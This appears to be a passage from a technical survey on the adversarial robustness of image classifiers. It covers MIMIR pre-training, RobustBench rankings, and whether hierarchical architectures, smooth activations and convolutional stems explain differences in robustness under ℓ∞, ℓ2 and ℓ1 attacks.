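### MIMIR rebuilds clean images from attacked ones

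AdvXL's gains come from both adversarial pre-training and a great deal of extra data. *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is a better test of adversarial pre-training alone, because its ImageNet experiments use only ImageNet-1k images. It adapts the masked autoencoder (MAE), a self-supervised method that hides most of an image and trains a network to fill in what is missing.

For a ViT and a 224-pixel image, one training step works as follows:

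1. The method hides 147 of the 196 patches at random, leaving 49 visible.
2. A single PGD step changes the visible patches by up to 8/255 per colour value. Since there are no labels, the attack tries to increase the error of the reconstructed image.
3. The encoder, which is the ViT itself, turns the 49 attacked patches into features.
4. A small decoder uses those features to reconstruct the whole image.
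5. The loss compares the result with the original image, before the attack.

Because the target is the clean image, the network has to undo the attack as well as fill in the hidden patches. The loss also has a second term:

loss = MSE(x, x̂) + λ · I(x + δ, z)

MSE is the average squared difference between the original image x and the reconstruction x̂. The features are z, the attacked image is x + δ, and λ is a small weight. I is the mutual information, which measures how much information the features contain about the attacked image and is zero if they contain none.

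The first term penalizes the encoder for losing information needed to rebuild the clean image, while the second pushes it to keep less information. The perturbation δ should therefore be the easiest information to discard, since it is useless for the reconstruction.

Xu and colleagues support this with a lower limit on the mutual information. Let p be the probability that an ordinary classifier gives the attacked image and the reconstruction different labels. With ten equally likely labels, the features must carry at least

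log₂ 10 − H(p) − p · log₂ 9 bits

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. If the labels never differ, the minimum is 3.32 bits. If they differ half the time, it is 0.74 bits, and at p = 0.9 it reaches zero. Features with very little information about the attacked image thus can't keep reproducing the wrong label that the attack caused.

However, the limit doesn't guarantee robustness, because features containing no information would also satisfy it. Only the reconstruction error rules them out. The further argument that the penalty removes only information about the perturbation assumes that the perturbation is independent of the image. Xu and colleagues consider this a mild assumption for a perturbation that works on every image, but MIMIR computes a new one for each image. Mutual information is also very hard to measure for large images, so the training instead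 uses HSIC, a statistical measure of dependence.

After 800 epochs, Xu and colleagues discard the decoder, give the encoder a new classification layer with random weights, and begin adversarial training with labels. This adversarial training is essential for robustness. When they instead trained a ViT-S from MIMIR weights on unaltered images, its accuracy under PGD was 0.18%.

### How much MIMIR helps a ViT

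To separate the effects of the method's parts, Xu and colleagues adversarially trained a ViT-S for 100 epochs from different starting weights. They used a one-step attack in all but one case.

| Starting weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.02% | 31.40% |
| Clean, ImageNet-1k | 67.04% | 33.70% |
| MAE | 69.98% | 35.64% |
| MAE with attacks, no information term (two-step training) | 69.96% | 36.90% |
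| MIMIR | 71.02% | 37.22% |

MIMIR pre-training added 5.8 points compared with random weights, and ordinary MAE pre-training added 4.2. Masked pre-training therefore accounted for most of the gain, and MIMIR's attacks and information term added the other 1.6 points.

The network pre-trained with attacks but no information term at first scored only 19.32%. It had learned to resist the one-step attack used in training but not stronger ones, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Training with a two-step attack fixed this. The MIMIR network scored 38.16% with two-step training, so the information term added about 1.3 points. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain this gain, since three repeated MIMIR runs had a standard deviation of 0.08 points under PGD.

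Choices made after pre-training mattered at least as much. Replacing the two PGD steps with two steps of Auto-PGD raised the MIMIR network's robust accuracy from 38.16% to 42.86%, and extending adversarial training from 100 to 300 epochs raised it to 46.10%.

This last figure is 2.1 points above the 44.04% that Singh and colleagues got from a clean checkpoint, also with 300 epochs and two Auto-PGD steps. The total computation was probably similar. Each of MIMIR's 800 epochs needs two passes but processes only a quarter of the patches, so together they take about as much computation as 400 full passes, compared with about 300 for a typical clean checkpoint. So for a small isotropic network, the kind of checkpoint may still matter after a long run.

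MIMIR's advantage is less certain for ViT-B. Xu and colleagues report 54.28% after 300 epochs, against 50.30% for the ViT-B of Singh and colleagues, which they also list at 300 epochs. But Singh and colleagues describe a plain ViT-B that was trained for only 50 epochs and scored 50.02%. The ViT-B of Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal is a fairer comparison. It scored 53.5% after 300 epochs, only 0.8 points below MIMIR.

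### MIMIR and Swin

Neither Swin nor ConvNeXt can simply skip hidden patches, because both need a complete grid. Xu and colleagues adapted Swin by regrouping the visible patches within its windows, and ConvNeXt by using convolutions that ignore the gaps. They then compared the results with the best published networks of the same design:

| Network | Earlier result | Adversarial epochs | With MIMIR | Adversarial epochs |
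|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 48.08% | 300 | 48.44% | 300 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.60% | 300 | 48.76% | 300 |
| Swin-B | 56.16% | 300 | 55.90% | 150 |
| Swin-L | 59.56% | 300 | 59.68% | 100 |

The differences amount to 6 to 18 of the 5,000 test images, too few to show a gain. MIMIR may have saved time, since its Swin-L matched the earlier Swin-L with a third as many epochs of adversarial training on labels, but that count excludes its 800 epochs of pre-training. Xu and colleagues also didn't train a Swin with the same recipe but without MIMIR, so the table can't show how much MIMIR contributed to either Swin.

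The starting weights of this Swin-L are clearer than those of its closest rival. Xu and colleagues state that they trained all their models from scratch, and they name no outside checkpoint. This implies that the Swin-L's adversarial training started from MIMIR weights, which were trained on ImageNet-1k from random initialization. If so, a Swin-L can reach the top of RobustBench without ImageNet-21k.

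It is unclear whether the second-place Swin-L did the same. Wang and co-authors list it with 300 epochs and no pre-trained weights. This conflicts with the indirect evidence that it started from an ImageNet-21k checkpoint, but they too may only have copied the default schedule.

### From 4/255 to 8/255

A robust checkpoint can also save work when the attacker becomes stronger. Singh and colleagues took networks they had trained at 4/255 and continued for 25 epochs at 8/255, twice the usual limit. They compared these with networks that other researchers had trained at 8/255 from the start:

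| Network | Training at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | From the start | 54.9% | 19.7% |
| XCiT-S | From the start | 63.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | Last 25 epochs | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| XCiT-L | From the start | 69.2% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | Last 25 epochs | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | Last 25 epochs | 71.7% | 33.2% |

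The ConvNeXt-B beat XCiT-L by 4.5 points, and even the ConvNeXt-T beat XCiT-L with under a third as many weights. However, the ConvNeXt-B was already ahead before the extra training. When trained only at 4/255, it scored 30.4% in a separate test at 8/255, 1.7 points more than XCiT-L. The extra 25 epochs added the other 2.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points.

XCiT-L trained for 110 epochs in total, while the ConvNeXt-B started from a clean checkpoint and had already trained for 250 epochs at 4/255. The results show that a network can adapt to a larger limit quickly, which is useful to anyone who already has a robust checkpoint, but not that starting at 4/255 gives a better final network than starting at 8/255. Testing that would require a ConvNeXt-B trained at 8/255 throughout, for the same total number of epochs.

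### CIFAR-10 and generated images

On CIFAR-10, where the usual limit is 8/255, the top of the ranking looks quite different. Wide ResNets hold the leading places, and nearly all of them trained on images made by a generative model. Networks easily overfit to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. These are some of the entries in the table published by RobustBench:

| Network | Additional images | Robust accuracy |
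|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million generated | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million generated | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | None | 58.09% |
| XCiT-L12 | ImageNet, through a robust checkpoint | 57.58% |

The best network in the ranking trained without additional images of any kind is the WideResNet-34-20, which is more than 15 points behind the leader, a network trained with 6,000 generated images for every real one. The quality of the generated images also seems to matter. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with 100 million images from an older study scored 63.38%, nearly 4 points less than the same architecture with 20 million newer ones, although the training recipes may also differ.

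A robust ImageNet checkpoint has been much less effective on CIFAR-10. When Singh and colleagues transferred their 8/255 ConvNeXt-B to that dataset, it scored 58.17%, about the same as XCiT-L12. The million photographs used to train these checkpoints are larger than CIFAR-10 images and mostly show other kinds of objects, while the generated images resemble CIFAR-10. Singh and colleagues expected more careful tuning to improve the result, but it is over 15 points below the leader's.

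A transformer can overtake the wide ResNets on small images if it has enough data, so the ResNets' lead may not mean that convolution suits such images better than attention. In 2025, researchers at the AAAI conference reported 74.97% for a ViT trained with generated images, 1.3 points above the best wide ResNet in the table. The order of the architectures depended on how much data they had, as in AdvXL's experiments on ImageNet.

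### When a checkpoint's images count as extra data

The "Extra data" column in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table counts ImageNet pre-training as extra data, but not generated images. The network trained with 300 million generated images therefore gets the same mark as one trained on the original 50,000 images. This distinction makes sense if the generator learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, because no new photographs are then used in training, but the column doesn't show the large difference in resources. The CIFAR-10 table in the software's documentation, *RobustBench*, omits the column.

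A clean ImageNet-21k checkpoint should count as extra data in the ImageNet ranking, even if adversarial training uses only ImageNet-1k, because the finished weights depend on both datasets. A clean ImageNet-1k checkpoint or a MIMIR checkpoint should not count, since neither adds new images.

AdvXL uses extra data under any definition. Its text network is a further source of information that a list of the image network's training data would omit. Generated images can also have hidden sources, because a generator trained on web photographs carries some information from those photographs into its images.

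A yes-or-no mark is also too coarse. It would group a checkpoint trained on 13 million images with one trained on 1.3 billion, and it wouldn't show whether the images helped. Reporting the number of outside images, their labels and whether the network was adversarially trained on them would be much more informative.

Web-scale training data may also include copies of the test images, since the photographs in both ImageNet and DataComp-1B came from the web. Wang and co-authors report no check of their own for overlap between the two datasets.

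Overlap between the training data and the test images could have raised the ViT-g's score by a point or two, but it is unlikely to explain the whole 11.4-point margin over Swin-L. For a rough estimate, suppose the ViT-g would otherwise have matched Swin-L's 59.6%, and that it correctly labels every test image it has already seen, even under attack. Copies would then help only with the 40.4% of images it would otherwise get wrong. If 5% of the test images had copies in the training data, robust accuracy would rise by about 2 points. Explaining the whole margin would take copies of about 28% of the test images.

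## Whether the hierarchical design causes the advantage

AdvXL's billion-weight ViT beats every Swin in RobustBench, so a network doesn't need a hierarchical design to become very robust. But among networks of similar size whose adversarial training uses only ImageNet-1k, the hierarchical ones usually win. Liu, Dong and colleagues, whose Swin-L and Swin-B rank second and eighth, attribute Swin's advantage mainly to its combination of hierarchy and self-attention, which they think lets adversarial training concentrate on global features, such as an object's overall shape.

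This explanation has three parts: stages help, attention helps, and both work through global features. The experimental evidence is strongest for stages, but the size of their benefit depends heavily on the stem, the augmentation and the starting weights.

### Two explanations in the same paper

The paper's introduction presents self-attention as part of Swin's main advantage, but its conclusion no longer treats self-attention as essential. The conclusion instead attributes the results to three features of modern networks: cutting the input into patches, using larger kernels, and having fewer activation and normalisation layers.

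Four of the networks that Liu, Dong and colleagues trained help to show what each explanation can account for:

| Network | Stages | Patches | Self-attention | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Yes | No | No | 46.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Yes | Yes | No | 54.3% |
| Swin-S | Yes | Yes | Yes | 55.6% |
| ViT-B | No | Yes | Yes | 49.7% |

ConvNeXt-S comes within 1.3 points of Swin-S without any attention. That is 13 of the 1,000 test images, too few to show a real difference, so attention is unlikely to be the main reason for Swin's position. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* provides further evidence against attention, since convolutional networks with supervised pre-training often did best on its six small datasets. But it groups Swin and ViT together as attention-based, so its results can't isolate the effect of stages.

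ResNet-152 has stages but scores 8.9 points lower than Swin-S, so stages alone aren't enough to match it. The three features in the paper's conclusion could explain this gap, because ResNets lack them. The training recipe could also explain it, since the ResNets had a shorter schedule and a different optimiser.

However, those three features can't explain why ViT-B is behind. ViT also cuts the image into patches, and each of its blocks has as few activation and normalisation layers as a Swin block. Its attention covers the whole image, more than any kernel or window does. Swin-S still leads ViT-B by 5.9 points with little more than half the weights. Swin and ConvNeXt share a hierarchical design that ViT lacks, so hierarchy is the better explanation for the gap to ViT. The list in the conclusion fits the gap to ResNet.

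### Swin compared with ViT

The most direct evidence for hierarchy comes from two base-size networks that Liu, Dong and colleagues trained from random weights with the same recipe. Swin-B and ViT-B have almost the same number of weights, but Swin-B reached 57.3% robust accuracy and ViT-B 49.7%. Swin-B's clean accuracy was 1.9 points higher, which explains only about 1.3 points of the 7.6-point gap. The rest arose because Swin-B's correct answers were harder for an attack to change.

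Swin-B also outperformed ViT-B under other training recipes. Singh and colleagues tested EasyRobust versions of both models, each trained for 90 epochs against three-step attacks, and measured 48.10% for Swin-B and 43.02% for ViT-B. In Mo and colleagues' ten-epoch runs, Swin-B finished 9.1 points ahead of ViT-B.

The size of the gap is less certain, because Liu, Dong and colleagues based their recipe for all transformers on Swin's settings. Other researchers have trained much better ViT-Bs. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal's reached 53.5%, and Singh and colleagues' version with a convolutional stem reached 54.66%. The Swin-B scored 56.16% on RobustBench's larger sample, 2.7 points above the first and 1.5 above the second. A recipe suited to ViT and a different stem therefore remove most of the original 7.6-point gap.

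Swin-B also differs from ViT-B in ways other than its stages. Its patches are 4 pixels wide instead of 16, it has 24 blocks instead of 12, and it computes attention within windows. Of those 24 blocks, 18 work on a 14 by 14 grid, which ViT-B uses throughout. Most of Swin-B is therefore close to an isotropic network, and its advantage may come largely from the first four blocks, which process finer grids.

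### The claim about global features

ViT should learn global features more easily than Swin, because it compares all parts of the image from the first block, while Swin does so only in its last stage.

The closest thing to a test is a measurement of how much fine detail each network needs. Liu, Dong and colleagues filtered the fine detail out of images, then gradually restored it until the network gave the correct label. They averaged the amount of detail needed over all the images the network could label correctly. A lower average means the network relies more on coarse shapes.

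Adversarial training lowered this average for every architecture measured, for example from 28.1 to 21.6 for Swin-B, so robust networks do seem to rely more on coarse shapes. But this preference doesn't explain why one architecture becomes more robust than another. The adversarially trained ViT-B had an average of 21.3, slightly lower than Swin-B's, even though it was much less robust. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B were almost level at 22.8 and 22.5, although their robust accuracies were 34.1% and 56.8%.

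Without adversarial training, the order of the architectures reverses. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, ran AutoAttack on ordinary networks with a perturbation limit of 0.001, about a sixteenth of the usual one. ViT-S kept 48.1% accuracy, ConvNeXt-S 15.9% and Swin-S 7.9%. The ViT-S was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, but a DeiT-S without that pre-training still kept 43.1%.

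Shao and colleagues argue that network parts designed to detect edges and lines raise clean accuracy but make a network depend on fine detail, which an attacker can easily change. If so, the fine grid at the start of a hierarchical network is a weakness in ordinary training. Adversarial training might make it a strength by teaching the network to use only the detail that survives an attack. That would explain the reversal, but nobody has tested it. In any case, Swin has no built-in resistance to attacks, and it leads ViT only after adversarial training.

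### Convolutional networks with and without stages

A cleaner test of hierarchy would change only the stages. Comparing ConvNeXt with its isotropic version, which has the same type of block but not the stages, comes close to this. Singh and colleagues trained both versions, along with ViT-S, under four training schemes, with and without a convolutional stem. The table shows the hierarchical ConvNeXt-T's lead in points of robust accuracy. In the columns marked "with stems", both networks have a convolutional stem.

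| Training | Lead over isotropic ConvNeXt-S | With stems | Lead over ViT-S | With stems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 5.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Clean checkpoint, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 2.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 | −2.1 |
| Clean checkpoint, heavy augmentation, 50 epochs | 8.0 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| Clean checkpoint, heavy augmentation, 300 epochs | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

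The hierarchical ConvNeXt beat the isotropic one in all eight comparisons, although the smallest lead, 0.4 points, amounts to only about 20 images. These results are the best evidence that the hierarchical design helps, because neither network uses attention and both had the same training.

However, ConvNeXt-T has 28% more weights than the isotropic version and uses about 4% more computation. Moving from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-S, which adds 75% more weights and nearly doubles the computation, raised robust accuracy by 5.8 points after 50 epochs. A 28% difference in weights would add about 2.6 points if that gain came entirely from the extra weights, and a 4% difference in computation would add almost nothing if it came from the extra computation. Size could therefore explain some of the hierarchical network's lead, but probably not leads of 5 to 8 points.

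The effect of the finer starting grid is harder to separate from the effect of the stages. ConvNeXt-T begins with 56 by 56 positions and the isotropic version with 14 by 14, so the experiment changes both the size of the first patches and the way resolution falls. An isotropic network with smaller patches would help distinguish the two effects, but running every block on a fine grid would take far more computation.

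These results also provide a second comparison of attention with convolution. Without a convolutional stem, the isotropic ConvNeXt and ViT-S scored within 0.7 points of each other under all four schemes, with 44.2% and 44.0% respectively after 300 epochs. Replacing convolution with attention made almost no difference here, and little difference between ConvNeXt and Swin. With stems, ViT-S led the isotropic ConvNeXt by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Attention may help a little once a network has a good stem, but that benefit is smaller than most of the leads that ConvNeXt-T gained from its hierarchical design.

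Put together, the two studies cover most combinations of stages and attention:

| | Convolution | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Small, with stages | ConvNeXt-T: 48.6% | Not tested |
| Small, without stages | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S: 44.2% | ViT-S: 44.0% |
| Base, with stages | ConvNeXt-B: 56.8% | Swin-B: 57.3% |
| Base, without stages | Not tested | ViT-B: 49.7% |

The small networks come from Singh and colleagues and the base-size ones come from Liu, Dong and colleagues, so only comparisons within a size are fair. The networks with stages did clearly better at both sizes, and the choice between convolution and attention mattered much less.

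### The convolutional stem as a small hierarchy

A convolutional stem gives ViT some of what a hierarchical design provides. The stem passes the image through grids of 112 by 112, 56 by 56 and 28 by 28 before reaching ViT's usual 14 by 14 grid, and it doubles the number of channels at each step after the first. The rest of the network remains isotropic.

If this gradual reduction is what helps, networks that already have stages should gain little from a new stem. The results of Singh and colleagues fit this prediction well. After 50 epochs with heavy augmentation, the stem added 4.8 points for ViT-S, 3.6 for the isotropic ConvNeXt, 1.6 for ViT-M (a medium-sized ViT) and 2.6 for ViT-B. It added 1.0 point for ConvNeXt-T and almost nothing for ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-B. They also replaced the usual convolutional stem of InternImage, a hierarchical network, with a patch stem, and its robust accuracy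 stayed at 47.0%.

The extra ordinary training that came with the new stems doesn't explain why the isotropic networks gained more, because the ConvNeXts received it too.

One experiment compared different stems for ViT-S. Two of these stems each had four convolutions, with 48, 96, 192 and 384 channels. One halved the resolution at every convolution, while the other cut it to a quarter at each of the first two and then kept it constant.

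| Stem of ViT-S | Grid after each step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single patch step | 14 | 39.2% |
| Four convolutions, fast reduction | 56, 14, 14, 14 | 39.3% |
| Four convolutions, gradual reduction | 112, 56, 28, 14 | 43.3% |

The gradual stem was four points better, while the fast one was no better than a single patch step, so four convolutions alone are not enough. The comparison is imperfect because the fast stem used larger kernels for its first two steps and slightly less computation overall. It still suggests that ViT benefits from reducing resolution gradually, and that a few small convolutions at the start can provide much of that gradual reduction.

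At base size, adding stems more than halved the gap between the two architectures. After 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-B was 4.3 points ahead of ViT-B without stems and 1.8 points ahead with them. After 250 epochs with stems, the lead was 1.5 points. A hierarchical design may therefore bring only a small benefit beyond that of a gradual stem.

### Why ordinary ResNets fall behind

ResNets also have stages, so if hierarchy helps, they should have an advantage over ViT. Bai and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared a ResNet-50 (about 25 million weights) with a DeiT-S (about 22 million). They trained both for 100 epochs against a one-step attack and ran AutoAttack on all 50,000 validation images. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 26.41% and the DeiT-S scored 35.50%. After they changed the ResNet's activation function, it scored 35.51%, a lead of about five images over the DeiT-S.

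When Singh and colleagues retested both networks on RobustBench's 5,000 images, the ResNet-50 scored 35.54% and the DeiT-S 36.56%. The training recipes were similar, but each network kept the optimiser that suited it and only the DeiT-S trained with heavy augmentation. The scores are still close enough to show that a hierarchical design does not guarantee a lead over ViT.

An activation function is a function that a network applies to each of its internal values. ResNets normally use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when the value crosses zero. Swin, ViT and ConvNeXt use GELU, a similar function with a smooth curve.

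The jump matters because adversarial training uses gradients twice, once to build the attack and once to update the weights. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, separated the two uses with a smooth approximation of ReLU:

f(x) = (1/α) · log(1 + exp(αx)), with slope 1/(1 + exp(−αx))

With α = 10, the slope is 0.27 at x = −0.1, 0.5 at zero and 0.73 at x = 0.1, so a small change in the signal no longer switches the gradient on or off. In their first tests they kept ReLU for computing the network's output and used the smooth slope only for computing gradients:

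| ResNet-50 | Accuracy under 200-step PGD |
|---|---|
| ReLU throughout | 33.0% |
| Smooth slope for the attack only | 34.5% |
| Smooth slope for the weight updates only | 35.8% |
| Smooth slope for both | 36.9% |
| Smooth function throughout | 38.7% |
| SiLU, another smooth function, throughout | 42.3% |

Better gradients helped both the attack and the weight updates. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy by 9.3 points without extra computation, about as much as Bai and colleagues later gained from GELU. With ReLU, a second attack step added only 0.6 points, and doubling the number of epochs lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

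Smoothness matters even more for the gradient penalty that replaces adversarial training in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024). The method adds this term to the loss on unaltered images:

penalty ∝ ε · ‖∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)‖₁

The last part sums the absolute gradients over all the colour values. Multiplying this sum by the limit ε estimates how much an attacker could raise the loss if the gradient stayed constant within the limit. To reduce the penalty, training has to compute how the gradient changes, and ReLU's slope changes only in sudden jumps. A ResNet-50 with ReLU failed to learn under this penalty, while one with GELU was about as accurate and robust as after adversarial training. With the same penalty, a Swin-B reached 51.58%, compared with 56.12% after adversarial training.

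Smooth activation functions explain a large part of the gap between old ResNets and modern networks, but they can't explain Swin's lead over ViT, because both use GELU.

### From ResNet to ConvNeXt in small steps

Even with GELU, a ResNet-50 is much less robust than a ConvNeXt-T of similar size. To find out why, Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, changed one into the other step by step. They trained each version normally, then adversarially for 16 epochs with one attack step, and tested it on 1,000 images.

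| Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.1% |
| With GELU only | 29.6% |
| With a patch stem only | 27.4% |
| With GELU and a patch stem | 33.4% |
| + wider layers with separate convolutions for each channel | 35.0% |
| + ConvNeXt's division of blocks between stages | 35.5% |
| + blocks that widen in the middle instead of narrowing | 33.3% |
| + fewer activation and normalisation layers | 31.5% |
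| + ConvNeXt's type of normalisation | 34.0% |
| + separate layers for lowering resolution | 34.4% |
| Complete ConvNeXt-T | 37.9% |

GELU and the patch stem each did little alone but together added 5.3 points. One possible reason a patch stem helps a ResNet, even though replacing one helps a ViT, is that it removes the max pooling in ResNet's original stem. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small area and, as Xie and colleagues note, isn't smooth either. The new stem also uses patches only 4 pixels wide, so it avoids the abrupt jump to a coarse grid that ViT's stem makes.

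These results partly support the explanation in Liu, Dong and colleagues' conclusion. Patches do seem to help, at least with a smooth activation function. But using fewer activation and normalisation layers lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points. That is only 18 images, so it doesn't prove that the change does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that the change helps either. The list has no separate step for larger kernels, so that part of the explanation is untested.

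The steps provide little evidence about whether stages help, because every network in the table has stages, but they show that the division of blocks between stages matters little. ResNet-50 has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in its four stages, and ConvNeXt-T has 3, 3, 9 and 3. Switching from ResNet-50's division to ConvNeXt-T's lowered the original ResNet's robust accuracy by 0.6 points and raised the modified ResNet's by 0.5.

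Longer training confirmed the main result. After 100 epochs of training from clean checkpoints, a ResNet-50 with GELU scored 36.7%. Adding the patch stem and the wider, channel-by-channel convolutions raised the score to 44.0%, and a full ConvNeXt-T reached 46.2%. The modified ResNet was trained with up to three attack steps and the other two models used up to two, but an extra step usually adds only about a point. Croce and Hein therefore closed most of the gap between two hierarchical convolutional networks with three changes that involve neither stages nor attention.

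### How the recipe and starting weights change the gap

The training recipe can change robust accuracy as much as the architecture does. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a Swin-S without augmentation, label smoothing or weight averaging, and it scored 48.7%, one point below the ViT-B they trained with all three.

They didn't train a ViT without these techniques, so it is unclear how much of Swin-S's 6.9-point gain a ViT would share. In the 50-epoch runs of Singh and colleagues, heavy augmentation helped ConvNeXt-T but not ViT-S, and label smoothing made little difference to either. A short training run with heavy augmentation therefore favours the hierarchical network, even if both networks are trained the same way.

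The starting weights have the opposite effect. With convolutional stems and basic augmentation, ConvNeXt-T led ViT-S by 3.2 points when both started from random weights but trailed by 2.1 points when they started from clean checkpoints, because the checkpoint helped ViT-S more than twice as much. Heavy augmentation then put ConvNeXt-T 3.5 points ahead, and extending training to 300 epochs reduced its lead to 1.4 points.

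Each of these comparisons gave both networks the same augmentation, number of epochs and type of starting weights. Depending on which comparison they ran, a researcher could have concluded that ConvNeXt is clearly better, slightly better or worse. Matching the training conditions makes a comparison fair in one sense, but doesn't ensure the result will hold under other conditions.

The 300-epoch result is the most useful for judging what the architectures can achieve, since both networks reached their highest scores there. ConvNeXt-T's lead of 1.4 points is about 70 images, which is probably too large to be explained by the chance selection of test images. But the lead comes from one training run per network, and it could be due entirely to ConvNeXt-T having about a quarter more weights than ViT-S.

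Without stems, the hierarchical network led under all four schemes, by 2.5 to 7.3 points. The reversal therefore needed both a clean checkpoint and a convolutional stem. Plausibly, both make an isotropic network easier to train, which removes most of a ViT's disadvantage. If so, hierarchy helps partly by making training easier, and a long training run or good starting weights can provide some of the same benefit.

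The 7.6-point gap between Swin-B and ViT-B only partly fits this. Both networks trained for a long time, but they started from random weights and had no convolutional stems, which put ViT at a disadvantage. Repeating the long run with convolutional stems in both networks, once from random weights and once from clean checkpoints, would show how much of Swin's lead comes from its hierarchical stages and how much from conditions that favor it.

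## Whether the ranking holds for other attacks and other datasets

RobustBench's ImageNet table ranks networks by one test on one dataset, with perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ size of 4/255. The order changes under other limits, where a ViT-B is more robust than the Swin-B ranked above it in the table. On other datasets, the hierarchical networks usually stay ahead, but ConvNeXt tends to be more robust than Swin.

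### What the ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits allow

Unlike an ℓ∞ limit, the two other common limits restrict the whole change δ at once:

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ 2

‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ| ≤ 75

Here δᵢ is the change to one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-pixel image, the ℓ2 limit allows about 1.3/255 per value and the ℓ1 limit about 0.13/255. A network that withstands every change of up to 4/255 per value also withstands these evenly spread changes.

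The ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks are dangerous because they can concentrate large changes in a few values. An attacker can move four values all the way from 0 to 1 under the ℓ2 limit, and 75 values under the ℓ1 limit, which is enough to turn 25 black pixels white. By contrast, an ℓ∞ attack that moves every value by 4/255 has an ℓ2 size of 6.1 and an ℓ1 size of 2,361, far beyond both limits. Robustness to one kind of attack therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to another. The limits also differ in severity, so 50% accuracy under one is not equivalent to 50% under another.

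### ViT-B overtakes Swin-B

Singh and colleagues ran AutoAttack under all three limits on networks that had trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. These are some of the larger ones, in order of their ℓ∞ score:

| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B (Liu, Dong and colleagues) | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B (Liu, Dong and colleagues) | 55.8% | 44.7% | 21.2% |
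| ViT-B + ConvStem | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ViT-B, 50 epochs | 50.0% | 52.1% | 33.1% |
| Swin-B (EasyRobust) | 48.1% | 44.4% | 18.0% |
| XCiT-L12 | 47.6% | 49.4% | 23.7% |
| ViT-B (EasyRobust) | 43.0% | 47.3% | 27.1% |

The ViT-B with a convolutional stem ranks twelfth in RobustBench, but it beats the better Swin-B by more than eight points under both unseen attacks, ℓ2 and ℓ1. The three networks with the best ℓ2 scores are all isotropic. The weakest ViT-B in the table trails that same Swin-B by 13 points under ℓ∞ but beats it under ℓ1.

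The two EasyRobust networks, Swin-B and ViT-B, give the fairest comparison because they had the same training schedule and neither has an added stem. Swin-B leads by 5.1 points under ℓ∞, but ViT-B leads by 2.8 under ℓ2 and 9.0 under ℓ1. The Swin-B and ConvNeXt networks from Liu, Dong and colleagues are almost level under ℓ∞, but Swin-B leads by 3.2 points under ℓ2 and 2.7 under ℓ1. Attention may therefore matter more for unseen attacks than for the usual ℓ∞ attack. The tests don't include Swin-L, so they don't show how the leaders of the RobustBench table would do.

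Models with similar ℓ∞ scores can differ widely under other attacks. The ResNet-50 and DeiT-S of Bai and colleagues are only a point apart under ℓ∞, but under ℓ2 the ResNet-50 scores 18.2% and the DeiT-S 41.4%, and under ℓ1 they score 3.9% and 21.8%.

### What the convolutional stem changes

In small networks, a convolutional stem helps far more against unseen attacks than against the attack used in training. The table gives the stem's effect in percentage points. The first three networks were trained for 300 epochs and the others for 50. All started from clean checkpoints and used heavy augmentation.

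| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | +0.9 | +10.4 | +9.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | +1.7 | +12.6 | +13.0 |
| ViT-S | +4.1 | +12.9 | +11.6 |
| ConvNeXt-S | +0.1 | +7.0 | +6.1 |
| ViT-M | +1.6 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| ViT-B | +2.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |

At base size the benefit of the stem nearly disappears, and the stem slightly lowers ViT-B's ℓ1 score. The stem can't be the main reason for ViT-B's lead over Swin-B, because the plain ViT-B already has most of that lead.

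Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem has this effect, but their experiments rule out some simple explanations. The effect does not depend on the extra non-adversarial training that the networks with new stems had received. A ConvNeXt-T whose new stem began adversarial training with random weights still scored 47.8% under ℓ2, compared with 38.1% with the original patch stem.

Shrinking the grid gradually doesn't explain it either. For ViT-S, a stem that shrinks the grid quickly added almost nothing under ℓ∞, but it raised the ℓ2 score from 37.4% to 45.8% and the ℓ1 score from 16.5% to 33.2%.

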